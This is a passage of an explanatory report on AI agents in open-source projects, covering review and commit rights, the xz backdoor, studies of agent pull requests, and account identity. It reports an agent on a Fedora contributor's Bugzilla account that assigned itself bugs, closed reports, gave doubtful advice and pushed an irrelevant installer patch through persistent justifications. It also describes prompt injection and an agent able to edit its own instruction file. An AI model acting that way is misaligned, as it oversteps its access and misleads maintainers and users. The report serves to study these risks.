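# AI agents in open-source software communities: the security and governance of bots that commit code and take part in discussions

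## How do open-source projects decide who may change code and run discussions?

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy, change and pass on. A project keeps its code in a repository, which records every change, who made it and when. Many projects keep theirs on GitHub, a hosting platform that Microsoft owns. A project's community has a public list of bug reports and requests, called issues, and usually some mix of mailing lists, forums and chat channels. Companies pay some contributors, but a great many are volunteers.

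AI agents began contributing to open-source projects in 2025 and 2026. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps towards a goal. Given a bug report, it can read the code, write a fix, run the tests and submit the result from its own account or someone else's. Projects' rules for deciding whom to trust predate these agents. Manita and Amari (2026) point out in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that those rules assume an accountable person who can vouch for where the code came from and answer a reviewer's questions.

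### The path of one change

The team behind CPython, the standard version of the Python programming language, documents its procedure in unusual detail. Suppose a stranger finds that one of Python's date functions crashes on an empty string. She cannot fix the official code herself because she lacks commit rights, also called write access, which are permission to change a project's main code directly. Following *Lifecycle of a pull request* in the Python Developer's Guide, she copies the repository to her own account, fixes the function there, adds a test, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone with commit rights must accept before it takes effect.

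The project's automated tests run on the proposal first, and CPython's set-up generally blocks a merge while any of them fail. A bot also checks whether the contributor has signed the agreement that lets the Python Software Foundation license her code, and posts a comment with a button if she has not. She then waits for a review. The core team says that far more people send pull requests than can review them, and that reviewing is nobody's job. A contributor who has heard nothing for a month may post a reminder, and after another week may ask on the developers' forum.

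A reviewer who picks up the change will probably ask for alterations, and the two go back and forth until one of them is satisfied or gives up. Before merging, a core team member follows *Accepting pull requests* in the Python Developer's Guide, checking that the discussion on the issue tracker has reached a resolution, that all the tests pass, and that the change doesn't break existing programs without a strong reason. If the member merges it, the fix goes out with Python's next feature release, and sometimes in an update to an older version too. Undoing a bad merge requires another pull request. Core members are supposed to use pull requests for their own changes as well.

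Open-source projects control who may change code and run discussions partly by custom and partly through settings on the hosting platform. On GitHub, an administrator can protect a branch (a line of development, such as the main code). GitHub's *About protected branches* lists the requirements a project can set, such as a certain number of approvals from people with write access or successful results on particular tests. Administrators can bypass these rules unless the project turns that exemption off. A contributor can also add unreviewed code to an approved pull request unless the project cancels earlier approvals when the code changes or requires a new approval.

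### Roles and their powers

On a public repository, anyone with an account can normally open issues, comment and send pull requests. They can also review each other's work, though their approvals do not count towards the number required. Triagers, who sort incoming issues and pull requests, can label, assign, close and reopen them and hide comments, but cannot merge, according to GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*. According to *Triage Team* in the Python Developer's Guide, CPython's triagers should generally consult a core developer before closing a pull request, unless it is extremely unlikely to be merged.

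A committer has write access, which on GitHub allows them to merge code, delete anyone's comments, lock conversations and publish releases. This access also covers the project's automated workflows (jobs that the platform runs when something happens in the repository) and the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that those jobs use. Unless a project adds its own restrictions, anyone who can change the code can therefore also release it.

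Larger projects separate those two powers by appointing a release manager. While CPython's team is making a final release, only the release manager may change that release's branch, according to *Development cycle* in the Python Developer's Guide. At the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that is home to many projects, the *Release Creation Process* has a release manager prepare and sign the package, and the committee that runs the project then votes on it. The foundation has not authorised any process that skips the committee's approval or a human's signature.

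Discussions have their own authorities, called operators in chat channels and moderators on web forums. Many projects hold discussions on Libera.Chat, a text-chat network where each channel has a few operators. An operator can remove a person from the channel, as Libera.Chat's *Quick Ops Guide* describes, and the network's staff will not override an operator's ban, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. On the forum of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, moderators can suspend or silence users, delete topics and accounts, and see private details such as email addresses, according to Mozilla's *Who has which moderation powers on Discourse?*. An ordinary member with enough standing can also hide a newcomer's post by flagging it once as spam.

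### Earning access

Open-source projects give access to people whose work others have seen. According to the Apache Software Foundation (ASF) page *how it works*, Apache's founders gave a newcomer direct access to the code once the group felt that the person had "earned" it, and Apache projects still do this. They hold as much discussion as they can in public, partly to keep a record. A user becomes a contributor by taking part, a committer by invitation, and perhaps later a member of the committee that decides on releases and new committers. Projects differ a lot in what they require of new committers and in how they review committers' changes. *The ASF contributor ladder* distinguishes projects where committers change the code before colleagues review it from projects where review has to come first.

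CPython's procedure is more formal. A candidate must get on with people and have made a run of contributions that did not need extensive rewriting. *How to join the core team*, in the Python Developer's Guide, sets out the next steps: a core team member opens a seven-day poll, two-thirds of the votes must be in favour, and the project's elected steering council may veto the result. A mentor then watches the new member's commits for a while. *Becoming an OSS project maintainer is about trust*, an essay by a CPython developer, describes an earlier, looser process that required only a nomination, a couple of supporters and no objections.

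None of these steps establishes who the candidate is. Voters rely on the candidate's past work and on months or years of watching how the person takes criticism. This is usually decent evidence that the candidate cares about the project, because the work is tedious and few people would do it for long otherwise, but it offers little protection against someone willing to put in the hours for another reason.

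### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a small compression library that many Linux systems include. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, had worked on it as an unpaid hobby since 2009. A maintainer decides what goes into a project and looks after its code and community. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch to the project's mailing list. Jia Tan then sent more patches, which look fine even in hindsight, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

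The following April, someone using the name Jigar Kumar began complaining on the list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Another account, under the name Dennis Ens, joined in. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and limited time. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand the project over. Cox thinks both were probably sock puppets, false accounts posing as independent people, since many of the addresses appear nowhere else on the internet. By the end of June 2022 Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already", and by December Jia Tan was committing directly to the repository. In 2023 Jia Tan began publishing releases and redirected reports from Google's automated bug-finding service to Jia Tan's own address.

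The attack came in February 2024, in two parts. Jia Tan committed the hostile code to the repository inside binary test files, which are not human-readable. The script that activated it was only in the release package, which Jia Tan built and published, so a reviewer could have read every line of the public code without seeing that script. On the affected Linux systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through SSH, the standard tool for remote login, without logging in.

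Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because remote logins were using more processor time than they should. He published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the tainted versions had reached pre-release editions of two large Linux distributions, Debian and Fedora. Nobody is known to have used the backdoor.

This was a supply-chain attack, which harms a program's users by tampering with the code or packages it is built from. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) uses the project's commits, messages and GitHub activity to trace how the attacker gained trust. Only eight commits in 2.6 years of contributions were malicious. Most of the rest were documentation and translations, and the translations covered so many languages that the two researchers suspect a machine produced them. Such work keeps an account visibly active and attracts little scrutiny.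 (They date Jia Tan's first release to December 2022, while Cox gives March 2023, but the two accounts otherwise agree.) They found that, until the last weeks, the attacker's behaviour was very hard to tell from that of a keen volunteer.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a 2025 meeting on government software supply chains stressed how much they wanted to identify who had worked on the software they used. They also noted that a buyer of commercial software trusts the vendor, whereas a user of open-source software has to trust the code and the process that delivered it.

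For a human attacker, the hardest part of the xz attack was the waiting and the routine work. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make the routine work easy by generating believable contributions that build false credibility. This is a forecast, as the xz record contains no evidence of an AI agent. As a modest remedy, they suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that no person gains standing from them.

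### Conventional bots and agents

Projects have given accounts to programs for years. Most of these are conventional bots, which do fixed, predictable tasks. Dependabot, for example, proposes updates to the outside packages a project relies on. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Commit Bot for IRC* only announces new commits in chat channels, and anyone who wants it in another channel asks for it by sending a pull request to change its configuration file.

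A conventional bot can hold real power and still be easy to govern. One of CPython's bots, for example, closes a pull request and posts a standard explanation after a triager has judged it a clear breach of the project's guidelines on AI tools and labelled it as such. Anything such a bot does unprompted follows rules that a maintainer can read beforehand. The maintainer can test the script, approve it once, and expect it to keep treating the same event the same way. It may have bugs, but its range of actions does not grow.

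An agent has no comparable text to approve. At each step, its language model works from its initial instructions and whatever it has read since, which may include the issue, its comments, the code and web pages. Two differently worded reports of the same bug can lead it to edit different files. If its access allows, it may also do things nobody specifically requested, such as fixing a second bug it noticed or replying to a critic. Strangers write much of what it reads, and some may try prompt injection, which means writing text intended to make an agent follow it as an instruction.

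Approving an agent is therefore more like trusting a newcomer than installing a script, except that an agent's record is a less reliable guide to its future behaviour than a newcomer's. The operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs an agent and gives it instructions and accounts, can change the model or instructions overnight without changing the account's history. A script that asks a language model to pick one of five labels for each new issue is an in-between case. It will sometimes choose the wrong label, but a maintainer can still approve it once because a wrong label is the worst it can do.

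### Four modes of AI involvement

The term "AI-written" covers arrangements that differ considerably in who decides what. Manita and Amari distinguish four types, and the imaginary date bug illustrates most of them.

- **AI-assisted:** a person writes the change with an AI tool as an aid and remains responsible for it. The contributor fixes the date function herself, and her editor completes a few lines.
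- **AI-generated:** an AI system produces the substance, and a person reviews and submits it. She pastes the bug report into a chatbot, reads the fix that comes back, and opens the pull request.
- **Semi-autonomous:** an agent carries out several steps, but a person controls the final submission. The agent finds the cause, edits the code, runs the tests and stops. She decides whether to send it.
- **Autonomous:** an agent opens issues or pull requests, or posts comments, without meaningful human approval of each action. Here there is a real case. In February 2026 an agent with the account name crabby-rathbun sent pull requests to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, and to SymPy, a library for algebra.

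A single pull request can be both generated and semi-autonomous, because "generated" describes where the text came from, while "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" describe who released it. The classification also depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. If an operator clicks "approve" on forty pull requests without opening them, most maintainers would probably call those contributions autonomous, even though the operator did, in a sense, approve each one. The maintainers would have trouble proving it, because in all four modes they see only a proposed change and an account name.

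## How much code do AI agents contribute, and how does it fare?

Code changes made by agents often appear under a person's account, so researchers trying to count them, like maintainers, have trouble identifying them. Researchers therefore search for traces that particular agents tend to leave, and their totals vary enormously depending on which traces they choose.

### A census of 180 million repositories

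Khosravani and Mockus (2026) made the broadest count, in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched World of Code, a research archive covering more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and other platforms, for four kinds of trace left by agents, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They labelled 495 of the matches by hand to measure how often each method was right.

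| Trace | Example | Correct matches, April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands, an open-source agent | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", or an attribution trailer (a closing line that names who or what helped) | 90.5% |
| A suffix on the author's name | "(aider)", for the tool Aider | 86.8% |
| A configuration file in the repository | CLAUDE.md, for Anthropic's Claude | 92.0% |

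For configuration files, the check confirmed only that the file was genuine. A project can have such a file without ever using the agent, although 63.6% of the 21,078 projects with a Claude file also had commits bearing Claude's name.

Searching for only one kind of trace can miss nearly all of an agent's commits. In the October 2025 snapshot, searching by account alone finds 28,154 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching commit messages as well brings the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many.

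Between December 2025 and April 2026, 315,426 projects had at least one commit with an agent's trace. Within those projects, agents' share of activity, excluding conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. The share across all of open source must be smaller, because this calculation leaves out every project where the search found no agent. Robbes and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), estimate from more than 120,000 repositories that 22–29% of projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026.

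The census figures are best read as a lower bound. If an agent edits files on a developer's computer and the developer commits them without a trailer naming the agent, the commit looks like any other. GitHub's Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects in the December 2024 snapshot but left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. False matches inflate the count somewhat, but by far less than a factor of 30.

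Merging can also remove the record of an agent's work, because many projects "squash" a pull request, which combines its commits into one and may drop the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but 843 commits in the census. Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. A study based on either source alone would give a badly distorted picture of which agents contribute most.

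Counting only pull requests or only commits would distort the picture of what agents do. For Devin, an agent made by Cognition, new features make up 45% of classifiable pull requests but only 21% of commits, where bug fixes are more common.

None of this shows how many contributions were autonomous. A trailer is evidence that an agent had some part in a commit, but it doesn't show whether a person read the result before submitting it.

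### Security-related pull requests

Most studies of how agents' work fares use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 repositories that have at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and descriptions of these pull requests for security terms, read the 2,598 matches, and judged 1,293 to be about security, or 3.85% of the subset. The search would have missed any security change whose title and description used none of the terms.

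The largest group, 554 pull requests, added or extended protections such as login and access checks. Another 506 fixed particular flaws, and the rest mostly changed security settings or updated outside packages. Agents often bundled this work with other changes, especially restructured code, new tests and documentation.

Projects merged 61.5% of the agents' security pull requests that reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other pull requests. The median time from opening to closing was 3.92 hours for security pull requests and 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the rest. The difference was smaller for people's pull requests to the same repositories. Projects merged 79.2% of those about security and 83.5% of the others, with median times of 7.00 and 4.41 hours.

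Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers are especially wary when an agent touches security. They are probably partly right, since agents' security pull requests also drew more than twice as many comments. But most of the gap in merge rates between security and other pull requests seems to come from which agents did the security work. Codex opened about 65% of all agent pull requests but only about 22% of the security ones, and projects merged roughly 86% of its work in either category. The gap was 5.9 percentage points for Copilot and 3.7 for Devin, while projects merged security pull requests slightly more often than others from Codex and Cursor, a coding tool with its own agent. Claude Code had a gap of 15 points, but that figure is based on only 67 security pull requests.

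If the other pull requests had come from the same mix of agents as the security ones, projects would have merged about 64% of them, by a rough calculation from the study's figures. That leaves three or four points of the original sixteen. Size matters too. The gap disappeared among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions and remained only among the longest third, where projects merged 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others. (Description length is a crude measure of size, but the only one available for every pull request.)

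The seven-minute median also suggests that accepted pull requests often received little scrutiny. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Duma and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. In many cases, the person who merged the change had probably asked the agent for it.

### How an acceptance rate can mislead

Differences between projects can distort an acceptance rate, just as differences between agents can. Suppose two agents each send 100 pull requests to the same two projects, one lenient and one strict.

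| | Lenient project | Strict project | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 81 of 90 merged (90%) | 4 of 10 merged (40%) | 85% |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 merged (95%) | 40 of 80 merged (50%) | 59% |

Agent B has a higher merge rate than Agent A in both projects but a far lower one overall, because it sent most of its work to the stricter project. Now suppose the lenient project merges changes first and reviews them later. Over the next three months it reverts, or undoes, 30 of A's changes and 3 of B's, while the strict project reverts none of A's and 2 of B's. That leaves 55 of A's changes and 54 of B's in place. A's lead has shrunk from 26 points to one, and A has caused six times as many reverts as B.

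A single repository supplied 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests in the AIDev subset, more than a quarter, so that project's habits strongly affect any overall rate. Merge rates also vary by type of task. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports consistently high merge rates for documentation, dependency updates and automated workflows, and lower or less stable rates for work that requires a broad understanding of the project. Rates in several categories fell over time.

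A rejection is also weak evidence of bad code. Peralta and colleagues, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A project may reject a pull request because someone else has already fixed the bug, for example.

### After the merge

Several studies from 2026 follow agents' code after projects accept it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for reverts within 90 days of merging, using the AIDev subset and 4,027 human pull requests. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin and 11.5% for people, while Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from people. Codex had both the highest acceptance rate and the lowest revert rate.

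These revert rates are probably all too high. Kraishan took the most-changed file in each pull request and looked for later commits to it whose messages resembled reverts, so the method can count a revert of someone else's change to a frequently edited file. It also misses bad code that a maintainer rewrites without reverting it. The census, which counted individual commits, found revert rates of 0.9–1.6% for people. Claude Code and Aider were below the human rate in the same projects, and OpenHands was above it.

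Most faulty changes are repaired rather than reverted, so Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for later pull requests that fixed a specific merged change. Two people and then a language model checked whether each candidate did so. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent opened the fix 69.6% of the time. Codex did best on reverts but had the highest fix rate of the five agents, at 5.5%, so the ranking of agents depends on which measure is used.

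*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) covers the most recent code, tracking individual lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines at about the same rate as people's. However, bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 49% higher rate, though the confidence interval is wide (5% to 112%). After 180 days, they had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Automated scanners also reported serious security weaknesses 1.51 times as often per line in agents' code as in people's, though such scanners raise false alarms.

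*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much findings about the survival of agents' code depend on the method of analysis. It ran 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 repositories, varying such choices as how to follow a line when it moves. Code from agents that work under supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code in almost every version. People or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 of 22 versions when the analysis treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when it allowed for lines in the same repository tending to change together.

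Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data. They too found no overall difference in survival, but the higher rate of corrections depended on how they decided which commits were bug fixes. Agents' accepted code probably needs somewhat more repair than people's, since two studies with different methods suggest this, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

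### Fixes in security advisories

Agents also contribute to repairs that many users depend on. A security advisory, which is a public notice of a vulnerability, often links to the commit that fixed it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected all 35,774 advisories that GitHub had reviewed by late September 2026 and searched the linked commits for traces of agents.

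They found 498 advisories with a match, then discarded 29 because the "Devin" in the trailer was a human contributor. Of the remaining 469, 448 linked to a commit that explicitly credited an AI tool, and 21 linked to commits that only added instructions or settings for an agent. The 469 made up 0.05% of advisories published in 2024, 1.0% in 2025 and 4.1% in 2026, and the monthly share was 6.4–9.9% from July to September 2026. These figures are also minimums, because an advisory with no linked commit could not match.

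The vulnerabilities were about as serious as others from the same months, with 53.1% of high or critical severity compared with 50.3% of the others. GitHub did not review the advisories any faster. For those that began as a notice in the project's own repository, the median wait was 7.4 days, compared with 6.0 days for others published in the same months. Waits grew for both groups during 2026 as the number of advisories rose.

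An agent credited in the linked commit may not have written the fix. The commit may only add a test or copy the fix to an older version, and anyone can type the trailer that credits an agent. The study also has no data on who introduced the vulnerability, so it can't show how the flaws agents repair compare with the flaws they create.

### Implications for access

These figures give a project little reason to refuse a change merely because an agent wrote it, but they are much weaker support for giving agents commit rights. Revert and fix rates cover only changes that somebody chose to merge. An agent with write access could also merge changes that projects now reject, and nobody knows how those would have fared.

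Some evidence supports keeping human review. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, later commits changed agents' lines more often relative to people's lines. This relative rate was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share merged without review. This is a correlation, and the project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

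Averages are also the wrong way to measure the risk of rare, severe harm. Until the xz backdoor was discovered, Jia Tan's account would have shown a very high acceptance rate and very few reverts. An agent that handles a thousand issues well could still follow a hostile instruction in the next one.

For the same reason, a high merge rate doesn't show that a task is safe to hand over. Projects accept agents' changes to automated workflows more readily than most other changes, yet an agent working on these workflows can reach the project's passwords and keys. Projects would do better to set permissions according to what a task can damage.

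Much of the evidence on quality is already dated, because most of these studies use AIDev pull requests, which end in July 2025, and the agents have changed a great deal since. A project deciding about a particular agent would learn more from its own records of how the current version performs on each type of task, including any problems found in the few months after each merge.

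## Whose account does an agent act from?

A project can keep records on an agent only if it can tell which contributions came from that agent, which depends on the account the agent uses. The account also determines what maintainers can switch off when something goes wrong and whom they can ask about it.

### Apps, machine accounts, personas and personal logins

On GitHub, a company or an individual can register an agent as an app. A repository's administrator sees which permissions the app requests before installing it, and GitHub labels the app's posts as coming from a bot. An app can normally write only where somebody has installed it, so this method suits agents that a project has invited. A stranger's agent usually acts from an ordinary account instead.

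An agent may act from a machine account, a login that a person sets up and uses only for automated tasks. Some operators also give their agent a persona, with a name, an email address and perhaps a blog. The persona may have a machine account, or it may be only a name in the author line of a commit. Git, the program that records changes on GitHub and most similar platforms, accepts whatever name and address the contributor enters in that line. An agent can also act from its operator's own login, so that its work appears under the operator's name and picture.

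| The agent appears as | What others see | What can be shut off | Whom to contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registered app | The app's name and a bot label | The app, or its access to particular repositories | The app's developer, who may not know what a given user asked it to do |
| A machine account | An account name, which need not reveal that a program is using it | The account, without affecting its owner's | The owner, if the profile names one |
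| A named persona | A consistent name, plus whatever the operator publishes about it | The login behind it, though the operator can use the name again elsewhere | The operator, if known |
| A person's own login | The person | By the project, only the person's whole access; by the person, the agent's key or password | The account holder, who may be the operator or the victim of a theft |

GitHub's terms of service, in force since 27 April 2026, require a human to create every account. The person who creates a machine account accepts the terms, supplies a valid email address and takes responsibility for what the account does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner remains ultimately responsible. Most users don't have to give a real name, so GitHub may have the owner's email address while the maintainers dealing with the agent have neither a name nor an address.

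Each person may have one free personal account and one free machine account. This limit can encourage account sharing, in which agents or people share one login and others cannot tell who acted. Suppose someone runs three agents from a single machine account, where one sorts issues, another edits documentation and a third updates dependencies. If the issue-sorting agent starts following a hostile instruction, maintainers see only that an account with hundreds of ordinary comments has begun to behave strangely. To stop it, they have to block all three agents and then check the documentation and dependency changes as well.

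The terms also forbid several people from sharing a login, but this rule apparently does not cover a person who lets an agent use their account, because it is about people. GitHub's account rules do not ban that arrangement, although it is the hardest one for a maintainer to detect. Instead, they make account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts and require them to report unauthorised use promptly. This works as long as the account holder is honest and in control of the account.

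### The Fedora incident

In May 2026, developers of the Linux distribution Fedora discovered that an agent had been using a contributor's account in Bugzilla, their bug tracker. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), which the Linux news site LWN published on 10 June, the contributor had never been especially active, but his activity in Bugzilla went back to at least 2016, long before such agents existed.

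Fedora mostly packages software that other projects write, so a fix often appears in the original project well before Fedora's users receive it. The person assigned to a bug in Bugzilla is supposed to be able to fix it in Fedora itself. On 27 May Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to the contributor and copied two Fedora mailing lists. He had found dozens of bugs that the account had assigned to itself, although its owner did not appear to maintain any of the affected packages. The account had closed other bugs as soon as it submitted a fix to the original project, or when that project accepted one.

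It had also closed several reports as not being bugs. Some of its explanations merely repeated what the reporter had written. In one case it stated confidently that the fault lay in the firmware, the software built into a device, and advised the reporter to install a particular driver. Williamson thought this was a difficult and potentially problematic thing to recommend. Mistakes like these can do harm even when no code changes, because volunteers looking for work tend to pass over bugs that are closed or already assigned.

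The agent also got code accepted. It sent pull requests to several projects, including Anaconda, the installer for Fedora and some other Linux distributions. It described one Anaconda pull request as a fix for a bug that made installation fail. But the patch made the installer preserve a kernel option, a start-up setting for the core of the operating system, that seemed unrelated to the failure. Another developer, Eric Sandeen, took a quick look at the kernel's code and found that the setting was the default anyway.

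Williamson wrote that the agent answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, described the exchanges a little differently, writing that the replies were slightly odd but plausible and that the agent neither argued nor ignored the team's questions. His team had spent a lot of time reviewing what looked at first like the work of a keen new contributor.

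The code had already been released when Williamson raised the alarm. On 28 May Kolman reported that the team had reverted the change. Later that day, when someone asked whether it had reached a release, he checked and found two of the agent's pull requests in Anaconda 45.5, released two days earlier. Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that Kolman suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution. The team could make a new one the next day from code without the changes.

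### Who was behind the Fedora agent?

About an hour and a half after the first message on 27 May, Williamson told the list that the contributor had replied privately, saying that his credentials had been compromised and that he was not behind the agent. A public message in his name then repeated this and identified a GitHub account as his official one. It also gave a code word that he would use to mark anything he had personally verified, but anyone could have copied the word from the public list.

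Williamson noticed that the "official" GitHub account was an hour old. The recent emails did not read much like the contributor's earlier ones either, and their technical headers were different. He set out three possibilities on Fedora's list:

- The contributor was telling the truth and had regained control of his accounts.
- The contributor had been running the agent all along.
- An attacker still controlled the contributor's email and was writing the replies.

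Williamson could not say which was true. He had found nothing outright malicious in the account's activity, and the motive was still unknown when LWN published its report. The account's first suspicious action was a set of unexplained changes to a bug's severity and priority on 7 April, and such activity was regular from 12 May. The agent had therefore been working for up to seven weeks before anyone challenged it publicly.

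Nobody has publicly confirmed that the contributor's account was stolen, although It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* treats the theft as a fact. The long-standing account was the one in Bugzilla. The bad code came from other accounts, two on GitHub and one on the platform of KDE, a desktop software project, although the article describes it as coming through the stolen account. The contributor's ten-year history may have helped the agent in the bug tracker, but Kolman's team thought they were dealing with a newcomer, and the agent got its change into Anaconda much as any persistent stranger might have.

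This makes the incident more worrying in one respect, because an attacker could repeat it without stealing a respected account. Kolman warned that an automated attempt to imitate the xz backdoor could look very similar, though he did not think the agent was necessarily preparing an attack.

It's FOSS also notes that Fedora's policy on AI-assisted contributions holds the human contributor accountable, and argues that the policy could not apply to a stolen account. It would have applied in full if the contributor had been running the agent. But when a contributor denies this and nobody can disprove the denial, the project knows whose account was used but can't fairly hold that person responsible, much as if the account had really been stolen.

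### Cleaning up, and Fedora's new login rule

Kevin Fenzi, another Fedora developer, removed the Bugzilla account's owner from all his groups in the project, which should have stopped the account from reassigning and closing bugs. If the agent had used an app or a machine account, Fedora could have shut it out without affecting the person's membership, but the agent and the person shared one identity.

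Williamson reviewed all of the account's Bugzilla activity that year, corrected the affected bugs and warned the other projects that had received pull requests. He also said he would report the suspicious accounts to their platforms. One of the two GitHub accounts has since been disabled, and its comments now appear under "ghost", GitHub's placeholder for deleted users. *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* notes that this makes it difficult or impossible to reconstruct everything the agent did there. Projects in the same position would be wise to save a list of an account's contributions before asking a platform to remove it.

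The incident also revived an old argument about two-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. On 11 June Daniel Berrangé, an engineer at the software company Red Hat, urged Fedora to make it mandatory. Fedora had discussed this after the xz attack but had only recommended it for "provenpackagers", trusted members who can change most of the distribution's packages. Michael Catanzaro, who develops the GNOME desktop, replied that he used two-factor authentication for basically everything except Fedora, because Fedora's login system did not yet work well with it. Williamson thought Fedora should require it even if the experience was bad, partly because that would push people to improve the experience.

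Fedora's engineering steering committee then required provenpackagers to use two-factor authentication. The committee gave existing members until 24 September 2026 to set it up, and those who missed the deadline would lose their membership until they did (Maxwell, 2026).

This protects some of Fedora's most powerful accounts, but it would probably not have prevented the incident. Fabio Valentini, another contributor, had pointed out that Bugzilla uses separate logins, and he was unsure whether its ordinary login supported a second factor. A second factor also doesn't stop someone from opening a new GitHub account or giving an agent their own login. By November, several Fedora teams were considering a move from Bugzilla to Forgejo, an open-source hosting platform, according to the Fedora Community Blog (2026). If the new tracker used Fedora's own accounts, any login rule for those accounts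 could also cover bug reports.

### An agent that commits under its own name

The bcachefs project has been much more open about its agent. Bcachefs is a filesystem, the software that organises data on a disk. Its author, Kent Overstreet, works with an agent called ProofOfConcept, which has its own name and email address for commits and also helps users in chat.

*First Commits* (2026), a post on the agent's blog dated 18 February, describes three commits that list ProofOfConcept as author and Overstreet as reviewer. They contain about 900 lines of code for tools that store and display the project's test results. According to the post, Overstreet asked why he had to run a separate program to prepare summaries, and the agent's design turned out to be more complicated than necessary. The agent found a worse problem in its own work, a conversion tool that could have overwritten good test results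 with empty ones.

The post presents this as the first time an AI had authored commits under its own identity, through normal review, to a project it works on. That is doubtful, because the census by Khosravani and Mockus had already found tens of thousands of commits from agents' own accounts in its October 2025 snapshot, though it did not examine how projects had reviewed those commits.

The arrangement solves several problems that Fedora had. Other developers can search for the agent's commits, and they know that a language model wrote the code and that they can ask Overstreet about it. However, an author line does not show which login or key was used to upload a commit. An agent with its own name can still use its operator's credentials, and shutting it out could then require replacing the operator's keys.

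The agent's instructions, in a file called *POC.md* (2026), specify the name and address it should use. When the agent works alone, they allow it small, safe changes but call for a plan instead of a commit if a mistake could do wider damage. The agent apparently judges for itself which changes are small and safe. A commit of 25 March that reorganised the agent's own software, including this file, also lists ProofOfConcept as its author. The agent can therefore apparently change the repository that contains its instructions, so the limits in them look more like guidance than a safeguard.

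### What can an agent be held to?

*First Commits* claims more broadly that authorship is a matter of responsibility. According to the post, the agent will be responsible for fixing anything the three commits break.

If responsibility means responding when the code breaks, a well-run agent could do better than many people. It can read its old work, answer questions about it and write a repair. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents already open most of the fixes to their own merged changes. Projects often can't demand much more of human volunteers, who have no contract and may lose interest or change jobs.

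But the agent can be available only while somebody pays for the model, keeps it running and gives it access to the project. If Overstreet shut ProofOfConcept down, other developers could not make it keep its promise. He could also replace the underlying model but keep the name, so that a different system answered questions about the old code. The agent relies on stored files to know its past. It is instructed to read its latest diary entries at the start of each session to remember who it was, so it may not know about a mistake that was never recorded in the diary or the project's records.

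Penalties also work differently. Volunteers who repeatedly merge careless code can lose commit rights and a reputation that took years to build, and most would mind. Taking away an agent's access protects the project, but any real cost falls on the operator, who can register a new name and start again with the same model. (People can hide behind false names too, as the xz attacker did, but building up that identity took more than two years.)

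An agent cannot take on some obligations. It cannot accept GitHub's terms, so a human has to accept them for a machine account and answer for the account's actions. If ProofOfConcept's code destroyed someone's data, they could not recover money from the agent.

In practice, Overstreet is responsible for these commits. The post comes close to acknowledging this when it describes him as vouching for the agent's work with his own name. Listing ProofOfConcept as the author is still useful because it accurately records where the code came from, but it doesn't give the project anyone new to hold responsible.

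The arrangement therefore also depends on how carefully Overstreet reviews the agent's work. If he read every line, the project has roughly the assurance it would have had with a human newcomer's patch. But if he starts approving the agent's work without reading it, the commits won't show the change.

### Attribution trailers

A contributor can also disclose an agent's help in the commit message, whichever account the commit comes from. The usual way is an attribution trailer. For the imaginary date bug, the message might be:

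```
Handle an empty string in the date function

Assisted-by: ExampleAgent
```

There are three common forms:

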